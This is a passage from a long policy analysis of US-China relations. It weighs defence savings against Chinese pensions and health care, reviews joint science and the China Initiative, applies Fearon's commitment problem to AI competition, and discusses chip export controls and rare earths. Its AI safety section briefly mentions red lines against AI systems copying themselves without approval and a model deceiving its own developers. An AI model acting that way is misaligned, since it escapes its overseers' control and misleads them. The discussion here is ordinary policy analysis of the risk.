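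The urban scheme has the larger long-term deficit. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences predicted in 2019 that its reserves would peak in 2027 and run out in 2035 (Caixin Global, *Charts of the Day*, 2019). That date is now probably too early, because the government has since raised the retirement age. Public subsidies also delay depletion, and for pensions of all kinds they rose from 1.2 trillion yuan in 2018 to 1.8 trillion in 2023 (Caixin Global, 2025). *Delayed Retirement or More Births?* (Shi, Guo and Nie, 2026) puts the pension system's 2023 deficit at 0.73 per cent of GDP.

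China's social insurance funds, which cover health and unemployment as well as pensions, rely on government subsidies to stay in surplus. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) shows that the funds took in 1.46 trillion yuan more than they spent in 2025, but their income included 2.91 trillion yuan of subsidies. Without those, they would have had a deficit of 1.45 trillion yuan, or about 1 per cent of GDP. China also has a separate reserve for future pensions, which held 3.81 trillion yuan at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's social security fund reports 13.22 pct investment return in 2025* (2026). That would be enough to cover the subsidies for about 16 months at the 2025 rate.

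In January 2025 China began raising its retirement age. Over 15 years it will rise from 60 to 63 for men, from 55 to 58 for women in office jobs and from 50 to 55 for women in manual jobs. RAND's *China's Retirement Reform and the 2035 Statutory Working-Age Window* (2026) estimates that 48 million more people will be below the retirement age in 2035 than under the old rules. This should keep the working-age population roughly steady until the mid-2030s, and then it will shrink. The Asia Society's *Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change?* points out that the reform does little for people in the countryside, because many of them do hard physical work and have no proper pension to postpone.

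### What each scenario would buy in China

In March 2026 China raised the minimum pension for rural and non-working residents by 20 yuan (less than $3) a month, to 163 yuan. The Star's *A rare debate about inequality* (2026) reports that the increase drew unusual criticism from lawmakers at a session that also approved more military spending. Some delegates asked for 500 yuan a month, and a few for 1,000 by 2030. Pekingnology calculates that if the minimum rose by 20 yuan each year, it would reach 1,000 yuan in about 2068.

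With 188.2 million people drawing this pension, the 20 yuan costs about 45 billion yuan a year. The defence budget rose by 125 billion yuan in the same month. If the government had frozen the defence budget and given the increase to these pensioners, each would have received another 55 yuan a month.

A fall of one percentage point in the military burden would do far more:

- China's GDP in 2025 was 140.19 trillion yuan, according to China's National Bureau of Statistics' *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026), so one per cent is 1.40 trillion yuan.
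- Divided among 188.2 million people, that is about 7,450 yuan a year each.
- Divided by 12, it is about 620 yuan a month.

The average pension would rise from 287 to just over 900 yuan a month, roughly three times what it is now. It would also be well above 594 yuan, the minimum that Caixin Global gives for living in the countryside. The other scenarios follow in proportion:

| Scenario | Released per year | Extra pension per month | Average pension after the rise |
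|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spending, first year | $18 billion | about 55 yuan | 340 yuan |
| Flat spending, fifth year | $103 billion | about 320 yuan | 610 yuan |
| 10 per cent cut | $34 billion | about 105 yuan | 390 yuan |
| One point of GDP | $198 billion | about 620 yuan | 910 yuan |

The second row is the most interesting because it wouldn't require China to reduce its armed forces. After five years of flat military spending, China could pay the average rural pensioner slightly more than the minimum living standard, assuming its economy and tax revenue kept growing as expected. In the US, five years of flat military spending would cover only about a fifth of the Social Security gap.

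The difference comes from how little these pensioners receive now. A minimum of 500 yuan would cost about 760 billion yuan a year, or 0.54 per cent of GDP. Bonthuis, Cao and Freudenberg call the current benefits inadequate in their IMF working paper *Population Aging and Pension Reforms in China* (2026), and examine the effects of doubling them. Doubling the 2025 average benefit would cost just under 0.5 per cent of GDP. A minimum of 1,000 yuan would cost about 1.9 trillion yuan a year, almost exactly the official defence budget.

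These figures also weaken the claim that rural pensioners are poor because of the arms race. Pekingnology notes that China is building a 1.2 trillion yuan hydropower project in Tibet and spends heavily to subsidise new cars and appliances, and argues that officials distrust spending that leaves people free to choose what to buy. Officials usually reply that pensions are hard to cut once raised, which is a serious point in a country ageing this fast. Either way, a government that could already afford a minimum pension of 500 yuan and has chosen not to pay it might also choose not to spend savings from defence on pensions.

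### Health care in China

About 95 per cent of people in China have basic medical insurance, and the system spent 3 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's basic medical insurance covers 1.33 bln people* (2026). But the insurance often covers too little, and households paid about 27 per cent of the country's health costs themselves in 2023, or nearly 2.5 trillion yuan. Their share was less than half what it had been in 2001, but US patients pay only about 10 per cent directly, on top of their insurance premiums. One per cent of China's GDP would cover more than half of what Chinese households pay.

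A smaller cut in military spending, of 10 per cent, would save about 240 billion yuan. The government contributes 724 yuan a year towards the health insurance of each of the 942 million people in the scheme for rural and non-working residents, and the saving would pay for another 255 yuan each, an increase of 35 per cent. Residents also pay a premium, which was 400 yuan in 2025. That is more than two months' income for a villager living on the minimum pension, so the government might do more good by paying the premium for the oldest and poorest people than by raising the subsidy for everyone.

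Higher pensions could reach people within months, but care for frail old people would take longer to expand because more staff would have to be trained first. China's new long-term care insurance paid out only 18.6 billion yuan in 2025, to 1.9 million people. A 10 per cent cut in military spending would provide 13 times as much, but China has only 1.4 million workers in elderly care for 323 million people aged 60 or over.

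### Who pays in China

Defence makes up 42 per cent of the central government's own spending, as listed by the Ministry of Finance. Local governments account for 85 per cent of spending in the general public budget, including most health spending, and share the cost of pensions. In 2025 the coastal province of Fujian, excluding the city of Xiamen, received 4.5 billion yuan from the central government for residents' pensions and budgeted 11.3 billion from provincial and local funds, according to the Fujian Department of Human Resources and Social Security's *2025年度中央对福建省城乡居民基本养老保险转移支付绩效自评报告*. Poorer inland provinces get a larger share of this funding from Beijing.

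A saving on China's army would appear in the central budget, but provinces and counties pay many of the health and pension bills. The central government already plans to transfer 10.4 trillion yuan to local governments in 2026, including 1.25 trillion for pensions. It could increase these transfers in the next budget without the separate legislation that the US Congress would have to pass.

Some of the money might still not reach pensioners. Local governments have 54.8 trillion yuan of official debt, and falling land sales have cut one of their main sources of income. A county that received more for pensions could reduce its own contribution and use the difference to pay teachers or creditors. The central government could prevent some of this by raising the national minimum pension and paying for the whole increase itself.

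Beijing also has to consider its own debt. The official deficit for 2026 is 5.89 trillion yuan, about 4 per cent of GDP, but the budget allows another 6 trillion yuan of special bonds outside that figure. Together they equal about 8 per cent of GDP, so freeing up a full percentage point of GDP would replace only about an eighth of the year's new borrowing.

### Will ageing force both countries to spend less on arms?

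Some scholars think the two governments will have to restrain their military spending even without a settlement. In *A Geriatric Peace?* (2007), the American political scientist Mark Haas argued that pensions and health care would leave the great powers too little money for major increases in arms. He also expected soldiers' pay and pensions to take a growing share of military budgets, at the expense of weapons. Haas thought these pressures would help the US stay ahead, since its population was ageing more slowly than its rivals'.

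The trustees expect the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare to rise from 9.4 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 12.5 per cent in 2050. That increase of 3.1 points equals the share of GDP that the US now spends on its military. Even if the US abolished its armed forces, the savings would only just cover the growth in these two programmes, so Congress will need other sources of money. If it raises taxes or borrows to pay for pensions, it can do the same to maintain military spending.

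Experience so far mostly supports the view that governments will borrow or hold down welfare first. In 1983, during President Reagan's military build-up, Social Security was within months of being unable to pay full benefits. Congress raised payroll taxes, began to tax some benefits and scheduled a rise in the retirement age from 65 to 67. Japan has one of the world's oldest populations and a very large public debt, yet it has sharply increased its military spending. The IMF's study of past military booms also found that governments borrowed most of the extra money. In China's 2026 budget, defence grew by 7 per cent and total spending by 4.4 per cent, while rural pensions rose by 20 yuan.

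Ageing could even make the rivalry more dangerous for a while. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue in *Danger Zone* (2022) that a rising power which expects to weaken may take risks while it is still strong, and that China is in that position. Their argument depends on what China's leaders believe about their own future, which outsiders can't observe directly. Leaders who expected a long decline might equally decide to settle while they could still get good terms.

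AI gives both governments another reason to put off the choice. If it makes workers much more productive, a smaller workforce could support more pensioners, and a finance minister who expects this might see winning the AI race as a way to pay for old age. RAND lists AI among the factors that will determine how much China gains from later retirement. Faster growth would only partly help American pensions, however, because workers who earn more also become entitled to larger pensions. This year the trustees raised their forecast of real wage growth up to 2035 from 1.44 to 1.72 per cent a year. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, the trustees' more optimistic economic assumptions reduced the 75-year shortfall by just 0.10 per cent of taxable wages, and 4.42 per cent remained.

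## What joint science has produced and could produce

Some gains from better relations would need very little public money. In the 1990s American and Chinese doctors tested a cheap vitamin pill that prevents a severe birth defect. They needed permission to work together more than anything else. How much a settlement would help science therefore depends mainly on rules and trust, and much less on what either government saves on defence.

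### The 1979 agreement

President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) describes it as the first major agreement between the two governments and says the US wanted it partly as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. The agreement sets general terms, such as making results public unless both sides agree otherwise, but commits neither side to any project. Government agencies have signed about 70 agreements of their own under it, on subjects from farming to nuclear fusion.

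The agreement lapsed in August 2024, and in December the two governments renewed it for five years with three changes requested by the US. According to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, it now covers only the natural sciences and only work between governments, whereas China had always read the old text as encouraging universities to cooperate too. Under the new text, neither side should arbitrarily detain visiting scientists or stop them from leaving, and a new annex covers data sharing. The State Department said the agreement would not help to develop "critical and emerging technologies", a category that includes AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The agreement remains in force, but CSIS describes cooperation between the two governments as highly constrained.

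### The folic acid trial

In the first month of pregnancy a tube of tissue closes to form the brain and spinal cord. If it stays open, the baby may die or have paralysed legs. By 1991 a British-led trial had shown that a large dose of folic acid, a B vitamin, prevented most cases in women who had already had an affected pregnancy. American health officials then recommended a tenth of that dose, 400 micrograms a day, to all women who might become pregnant, although no large study had tested that amount on its own.

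China was a good place to test it because the defects were unusually common in the north, and couples had a medical examination before marriage, so doctors could enrol women before they conceived. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Beijing Medical University asked women in one northern and two southern provinces to take the pill daily from that examination until the end of the third month of pregnancy. In 1999, Robert Berry and colleagues reported results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for 247,831 women, about 130,000 of whom had taken folic acid at some point.

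| Cases per 1,000 pregnancies | No folic acid | Folic acid before and after conception | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern China | 4.8 | 1.0 | 79% |
| Southern China | 1.0 | 0.6 | about 40% |

The study had to be large because the defects are rare. At the southern rate, 10,000 untreated women would have about ten cases, too few to measure a 40 per cent reduction reliably. The researchers did not assign women to the pill at random, so those who took it may have been healthier or had better care. Such differences are unlikely to explain a reduction of almost four-fifths, especially since earlier randomised trials had also found a reduction.

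The US had already ordered millers to add folic acid to flour from 1998, so the trial confirmed existing American policy. Its main contribution was to show that the small dose works by itself, even where the defects are less common. In 2009 China began giving rural women nationwide free folic acid. CSIS credits the research with helping to prevent millions of birth defects, which probably gives one study too much credit for a policy that several trials supported.

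### Investigating the scientists

From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that also targeted universities. *MIT Technology Review* found that only about a quarter of the defendants it could identify had been convicted by late 2021, and many of the cases against academics concerned undeclared Chinese funding rather than stolen secrets. Thorp, the editor of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that there was very little evidence of anyone passing real trade secrets to China. Police arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped the case a year later. He has since moved from semiconductor research to fluid dynamics.

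A separate set of investigations affected more scientists. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most American medical research, asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90 per cent of the cases concerned China. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) report these figures in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* and also measure the investigations' effect on research.

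One study compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with scientists in other foreign countries. Citations fell in both groups after 2018, because newer papers have had less time to collect them. On a logarithmic scale, the average fell by 0.96 for the scientists with Chinese co-authors and by 0.87 for the others. The difference of 0.09 means the first group received roughly 9 per cent fewer citations than if its average had fallen only as much as the second group's. Adjusting for earlier output and Asian heritage raises the gap to about 10 per cent. The number of papers hardly changed.

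Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers had become worse or whether other scientists had become less willing to cite them. The pandemic also complicates the result, since China closed its borders for longer than most countries. But Covid alone would not explain why the gap began to open in 2019, before the pandemic, or why it was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money. Scientists didn't make up for the loss by working with other countries. In interviews, several said they avoided new projects with China because a mistake in the paperwork could bring an investigation. One almost had to close a laboratory after the NIH suspended its funding.

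Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, studied grants in a wider range of fields. They compared 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with colleagues from other countries. After 2019 the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the second. Some of the gap may be money they never applied for. Changing topics helped scientists recover funding in less sensitive fields, but not in areas such as nanotechnology and electronics, and it didn't protect scientists of Asian descent.

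Chinese science suffered too. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024) used the Scopus database to follow Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans before the China Initiative. The average quality of both their papers and their co-authors fell. A 2023 version of the paper also found that these researchers turned away from American partners and towards basic research. If the aim was to slow China down, the policy had some success, but Jia and colleagues found that the fields it hit hardest grew more slowly in both countries.

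### Visas, data and a ban on hold

Both governments have also made it harder for people and data to move between the two countries. Since 2020 the US has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support the Chinese military. In 2025 the State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, though Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 of them. The number of Chinese students in the US fell from about 370,000 in 2019–20 to 266,000 in 2024–25, partly because of the pandemic and better universities in China.

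China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires official approval before anyone sends "important" data abroad, and other rules restrict the export of genetic samples. In April 2025, the NIH in turn barred Chinese institutions from its protected databases of patient information.

The biggest change to joint research may be a rule that the White House budget office proposed on 29 May 2026. It would stop scientists from using federal grants for any collaboration with China or several other countries, unless a law or a political appointee allowed it. The Wolf Amendment has restricted NASA's work with China since 2011, but only on projects between the two countries. The new rule would also cover multinational projects. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, quotes critics who warn that one Chinese participant could force Americans out of an international physics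 experiment.

The proposal drew nearly half a million public comments, and about 88 per cent of a sample of 50,000 were negative, according to a *Washington Post* analysis cited in Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). Congress has blocked the rule only until 11 December, three days before Trump expects to receive Xi in Miami. The American Institute of Biological Sciences warns in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that some agencies are already writing parts of the rule into their own policies.

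### Fewer joint papers

Joint US-China research in critical technologies peaked in 2019, though the US is still China's largest research partner, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. Simon and Wagner (2025) estimate that joint papers have recently fallen by about 20 per cent, most steeply in sensitive areas of engineering. China's joint research with the European Union has continued to grow.

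Collaboration in AI has held up better, at least at the top conferences. *Wired* found that 141 of 5,290 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the main meetings in the field, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. That was up from 134 of 4,497 the year before, though the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent. These figures leave out most of the leading companies' work, which they no longer publish.

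### What a settlement could reopen

Disease surveillance is the best candidate, because both countries gain from early warning and the work costs very little compared with either defence budget. When a new bird flu, H7N9, infected people in China in 2013, Chinese scientists published its genetic sequence on the day they announced the first cases, and American laboratories began work on a vaccine within days. But a few years later China withheld samples of the same virus from the US for more than a year, and the US CDC cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 in the three years before Covid. A settlement could restore those posts and set a deadline for sharing samples.

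Clinical trials would benefit from China's large population, as the folic acid trial did. Patients with a rare cancer are easier to find among the two countries' 1.7 billion people than among the 340 million in the US. Companies now often have to repeat work. In 2022, advisers to the US drug regulator voted 14 to 1 that a lung cancer drug tested only in China needed further trials. If the two countries' regulators agreed in advance on joint trials and on inspections of hospitals and data, one trial could serve both countries.

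Fusion research aims to generate power by joining atomic nuclei. Both countries belong to ITER, an international project building a fusion reactor in France. American scientists have also run experiments on EAST, a Chinese reactor that held a plasma for 1,066 seconds in January 2025. Zhang reports that the proposed grant rule would affect grants for work at EAST but not the money Congress gives to ITER. Fusion is still far from supplying cheap electricity, so the gain from working together is faster research.

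A settlement could do little for joint climate research without domestic support. From 2009, a joint Clean Energy Research Center brought together more than 1,000 people for ten years, and officials on both sides praised it. Its political support came from leaders who wanted action on climate change. Trump has taken the US out of the Paris climate agreement twice, and friendlier relations with China wouldn't change his mind about climate policy.

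Defence savings could help pay for all this. A 10 per cent cut in American military spending would free up about twice the annual budget of the NIH. But China would still have to agree to share flu samples, and the US to admit Chinese doctoral students. CSIS sees cuts to American science agencies as the greatest threat to scientific progress in the US, and Congress could reverse those cuts without any agreement with China.

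### AI safety research without the governments

AI safety researchers have kept talking through the worst of the rivalry. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus prize essay, argues that joint work on governing AI grew after January 2025, even as official cooperation broke down. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks since 2019. They also wrote a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side, and updated it in January 2026. Another series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, produced a list of "red lines" in Beijing in 2024, including AI systems copying themselves without human approval. In 2025, 88 researchers from 11 countries, including China and the US, signed a list of research priorities in Singapore.

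Private foundations and universities pay for most of this work, so it doesn't stop when a president loses interest. The essay contrasts it with climate cooperation, which shrank when leaders withdrew their support.

The essay gives good evidence that the work continued but weaker evidence that it grew, because it lists meetings and documents instead of counting joint papers, and several of its examples began before 2025. Talking about risks is also easier than running experiments together. By the essay's own account, the results rarely reach policymakers. American security officials seldom deal with the people who attend these dialogues, and no process carries the glossary's definitions into US technical standards. Some of the Chinese institutions belong to the state, which makes their independence hard to judge. The two governments have since agreed to an incident channel, and definitions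 that both sides already accept would help them decide when to use it.

### The case for keeping China out

Opponents of cooperation object first to its military uses. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" directs civilian universities and companies to help the armed forces, so an American professor can't assume that a Chinese partner's work will stay civilian. In 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives found more than 8,000 papers that had Pentagon funding and co-authors in China. More than 2,000 of them had co-authors from China's defence research and industry, so the Pentagon was in effect helping to train a possible enemy's weapons scientists.

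They also argue that China has gained more from the exchange. The Congressional Research Service reports that US patent officials found over 400 Chinese patents that came out of projects under the science agreement and brought the US no commercial benefit. Some American companies thought the Clean Energy Research Center had strengthened Chinese competitors in electric cars. In 2019 China cut off access to coronavirus research in Wuhan that the US had helped to pay for. About 124,000 Chinese graduate students were in the US in 2023, against 469 American students in China. (That year was a low point after the pandemic. Before it, more than 11,000 Americans a year studied there.)

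These critics care about which country learns more. If China does, and uses what it learns to build better missiles, the US may be worse off than if neither country had learned anything.

Supporters reply that China now leads in many fields, so Americans have more to learn than they did in 1979. *The Trap of Securitizing Science* (Shih and Wagner, 2024) includes an analysis by Wagner showing that joint papers get more citations than papers from either country alone. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the best scientists are the most likely to find foreign partners, and a paper with authors in two countries has two sets of colleagues to cite it. The better reply is that the restrictions were badly targeted, since the losses that Jia and colleagues measured were in the life sciences, mostly in research that had little to do with weapons.

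### Can AI be kept separate?

Many researchers therefore want to restrict sensitive work and leave the rest open. *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) proposes that scientists sort research by security risk and rule out collaboration in the riskiest category. Researchers at Fudan University have also asked for clear boundaries between security and development, according to *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026). Written boundaries would ease the fear that Jia and colleagues found, since a scientist who studies birth defects would know that the work is allowed.

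The idea works well for folic acid but poorly for AI. Werbach (2025) points out in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that many dangerous uses of AI also have military value, so neither country is likely to give them up. Even safety research can help a rival's army, since a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably would also make it more dependable as part of a weapon. As biologists and engineers come to rely on AI, fields that once looked harmless will raise some of the same questions.

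AI is therefore easier to divide by the kind of information exchanged than by field:

| What the two sides might share | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|
| Definitions and forms for reporting accidents | Very little |
| Ways to detect a model that deceives its users | More reliable AI, including for military use |
| Tests of skill at cyberattacks | Goals to train towards, and a view of the other side's worries |
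| Training methods and finished models | The capability itself |

The first row is safe to share now, and no government would agree to share the last. Sharing the second is worth some risk, because a Chinese model that deceives its own developers is also a danger to Americans. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects falls mostly in the third row. For that row, the two governments could explain how they run a test while keeping the questions and scores secret. Each would learn whether the other was testing carefully, but would have to take its word for the results.

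## An AI lead, chip controls and promises that may not last

A government could lose a great deal by settling with a rival that is about to become much stronger, whereas it loses little by wrongly believing a rival's test results. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why such a settlement can fail even if both governments are honest, want to avoid a war and agree about which of them is stronger. The country that will become stronger can't commit now to keeping the terms later, and the other country knows this.

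### A promise that nobody can enforce

A simplified version of the model in Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how this commitment problem works. Every year, two countries, A and B, divide 100 points of benefits such as trade, territory and influence. A war would permanently destroy 10 of those points, and the winner would take the other 90 each year.

1. This year each country has an even chance of winning, so each expects 45 points a year from a war. An even split would give each of them 50, so both prefer peace.
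2. Next year A's chance of winning will rise to 80 per cent. A could then expect 72 points a year from a war and would demand at least that much for keeping the peace, which leaves B with 28 at most.
3. B would accept a promise that A will never take more than 55. A would be happy to make it, because 55 is more than it expects from a war this year.
4. No court can hold A to the promise once it is stronger. B therefore does better by fighting now, for 45 points a year, than by waiting for 28.

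A could offer B all 100 points this year. Compared with fighting, B would gain 55 points at first but lose 17 in every later year, so it would be worse off overall by the fifth year.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Call the rise in A's chance of winning within one year Δ, and the share of the benefits that a war destroys c. If both governments care about the future almost as much as the present, bargaining breaks down when

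Δ × (1 − c) > c.

Here c is 0.1, so a rise of more than about 11 percentage points in one year is too much for a bargain to hold. If A gained its 30 points over ten years, three points a year, B would lose less at each step than peace saves, and a bargain could hold throughout.

In this account B fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack by A. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans, where its interests conflicted with those of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. A Russian promise of restraint would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. In Fearon's view, this fear didn't cause the war by itself, but it made Germany more willing to risk one.

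"War" in the model can stand for any costly use of present strength to secure a share of future benefits. Powell applies the same condition to coups and civil wars. Between the US and China, "war" could also mean banning chip sales or cutting off mineral supplies.

Fearon also suggests a partial remedy, in which the rising country limits the source of its new strength. For AI, a limit on chips and data centres, if the other side can monitor it, is therefore worth more than a promise about how a country will use the models that depend on them.

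### Could AI shift power that quickly?

Military power usually shifts slowly, because shipyards and armies take years to build. AI could shift it faster if it takes over much of the research that improves AI. If that research became five times as fast, a six-month lead would contain as much progress as two and a half years does now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, warns of a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

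For that to happen, a better model would also have to turn quickly into national power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that it would, and that within weeks a government could be using a new ability to find software flaws or coordinate drones. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disagrees in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He has studied more than ten technologies with many uses, and each took a long time to spread. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics, not new weapons.

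Both may be right about different kinds of power. Software can spread without new factories. Anthropic reports that with early access to its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker who had the same model first could have used those bugs to break in. Ding's examples are a better guide to navies and arms factories, where AI's effects will still depend on people, machines and budgets. A sudden shift is therefore most plausible in cyber operations. But Ding spends little time on the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. If it does, the past may be a poor guide to other kinds of power as well.

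### How far ahead is the US?

Test scores suggest that the American lead in models is small. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports estimates by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, that Chinese models were 6 per cent behind in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the year before. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent.

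Such percentages are hard to interpret. On Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March, according to Stanford figures cited in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Top scores on Arena are around 1,500, so the gap was about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. But people asking everyday questions may not notice a difference that matters a great deal in research or hacking. Public rankings also leave out models that companies don't release publicly, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April.

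Estimates in months suggest a larger lead. Anthropic said in May that American models were at least several months ahead. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as the US tightens its controls and acts against distillation (training a model on a better model's answers).

The American advantage in chips is much larger. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Private investment in AI is about 23 times as large in the US as in China, according to figures Fudan University cites. So the US is probably several months ahead in models and several years ahead in the means of building them.

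None of these estimates shows what would happen if American companies slowed down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the US through chip smuggling, distillation and other routes. The more Chinese companies depend on American models, the less they would catch up if American companies paused, because they would have fewer new models to learn from.

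### Settle now or wait?

A country that expects to grow stronger can get better terms by waiting, while one that expects to weaken has reason to settle soon or use its strength before it fades.

| What leaders expect | Best course for the US | Best course for China |
|---|---|---|
| The American lead will grow | Wait | Settle soon, or obstruct the US |
| The American lead will shrink | Settle soon, or tighten controls | Wait |

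Each government can now find evidence that waiting will help it. American officials can point to the gap in chips, and Chinese officials to the narrowing gap in test scores. If both believe their own evidence, both will wait. This may be one reason they have agreed on a warning line for AI accidents but not on limits to what either may build.

A government that trusted neither forecast would have a better reason to settle. It would give up the chance to dominate the other country in return for protection against being dominated.

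### Chips that China may buy but mostly doesn't

In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed US export controls on the H200, Nvidia's second-best AI chip. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau reviews each licence application individually instead of presuming it will refuse. The rule limits sales to China to half of what the maker ships to American customers and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

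By May the department had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none by late that month. Fudan University gives several reasons for China's caution. The chips must pass through the US for testing, which raises fears of tampering, and the US government takes a share of the revenue. China also doesn't want its essential data centres to depend on a supply that Washington can stop, and its own companies already made more than 41 per cent of the AI chips shipped in the country in 2025.

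Orders were still few in November, when Bessent said China was trying to build its own chips but was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the H200 remained the best chip China could buy.

American negotiators can't get much in return for licences that China hardly uses. China would concede more for Nvidia's best chips or the machines that make advanced chips, but the US most wants to withhold these because its lead depends on them. The controls therefore give the US strong leverage only if it is willing to give up part of that lead.

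### The rule of 16 November

Chinese companies got around the ban by renting computing power abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that a company with headquarters in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. That requirement still did not cover chips in data centres that Chinese companies rented from other owners.

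The bureau closed most of this gap on 16 November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which has these main parts:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau will judge each application on its merits.
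- Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, which gives them until about 17 February 2027.
- Exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.
- Systems that recommend products or videos to customers are exempt from the rule on remote access.

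The rule took effect on the 19th, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the same day. The controls and the diplomacy had already been affecting each other for some time. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Trump suggested the department may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations.

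Bessent's department helped write the new rule, as the bureau notes in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The people who negotiate with China about AI therefore also help decide how much computing power it can rent. They could use licences as rewards, since the bureau will decide case by case. But Chinese negotiators have reason to doubt that such a reward would last, because the US tightened these controls during a truce.

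The US has shown that it can cut off foreign access to AI models as well as chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to its two most capable models. The company couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, this was the first time the US had applied export controls to an AI model. The next day China's Zhipu released a model that anyone can download and keep, and advertised it as open to users in every country. Access to Anthropic's models returned within weeks, but foreign customers had learned that they could lose it suddenly.

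### Rare earths and the balance of threats

China's strongest reply is to withhold rare earths. It had 91 per cent of the world's capacity to refine them in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The truce suspends only some of China's export controls, and those on seven heavy rare earths remain in force.

Threats from both sides have kept the truce in place since 2025. Each government has seen the damage the other can do to its factories, and neither needs to trust the other as long as it can retaliate. The threat of retaliation works like the punishment in the repeated game described earlier, and the truce fails if one side stops fearing it.

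Both governments are working towards that point. The US is funding mines, refineries and magnet factories, while China is funding the production of chips and the machines that make them. Medeiros reports in *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties* that the Trump administration expects to end US dependence on Chinese minerals within one or two years, while most Western and Chinese experts think it will take at least five. If the experts are right, an overconfident American government could restart the trade war before it can do without Chinese minerals.

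The government that first frees itself from dependence on the other will have less reason to keep the truce. The other can foresee this, which is the commitment problem again. If Chinese leaders thought their hold over rare earths would last only two more years, they might use it now to extract lasting concessions on chips. They might also settle while they still had something to offer.

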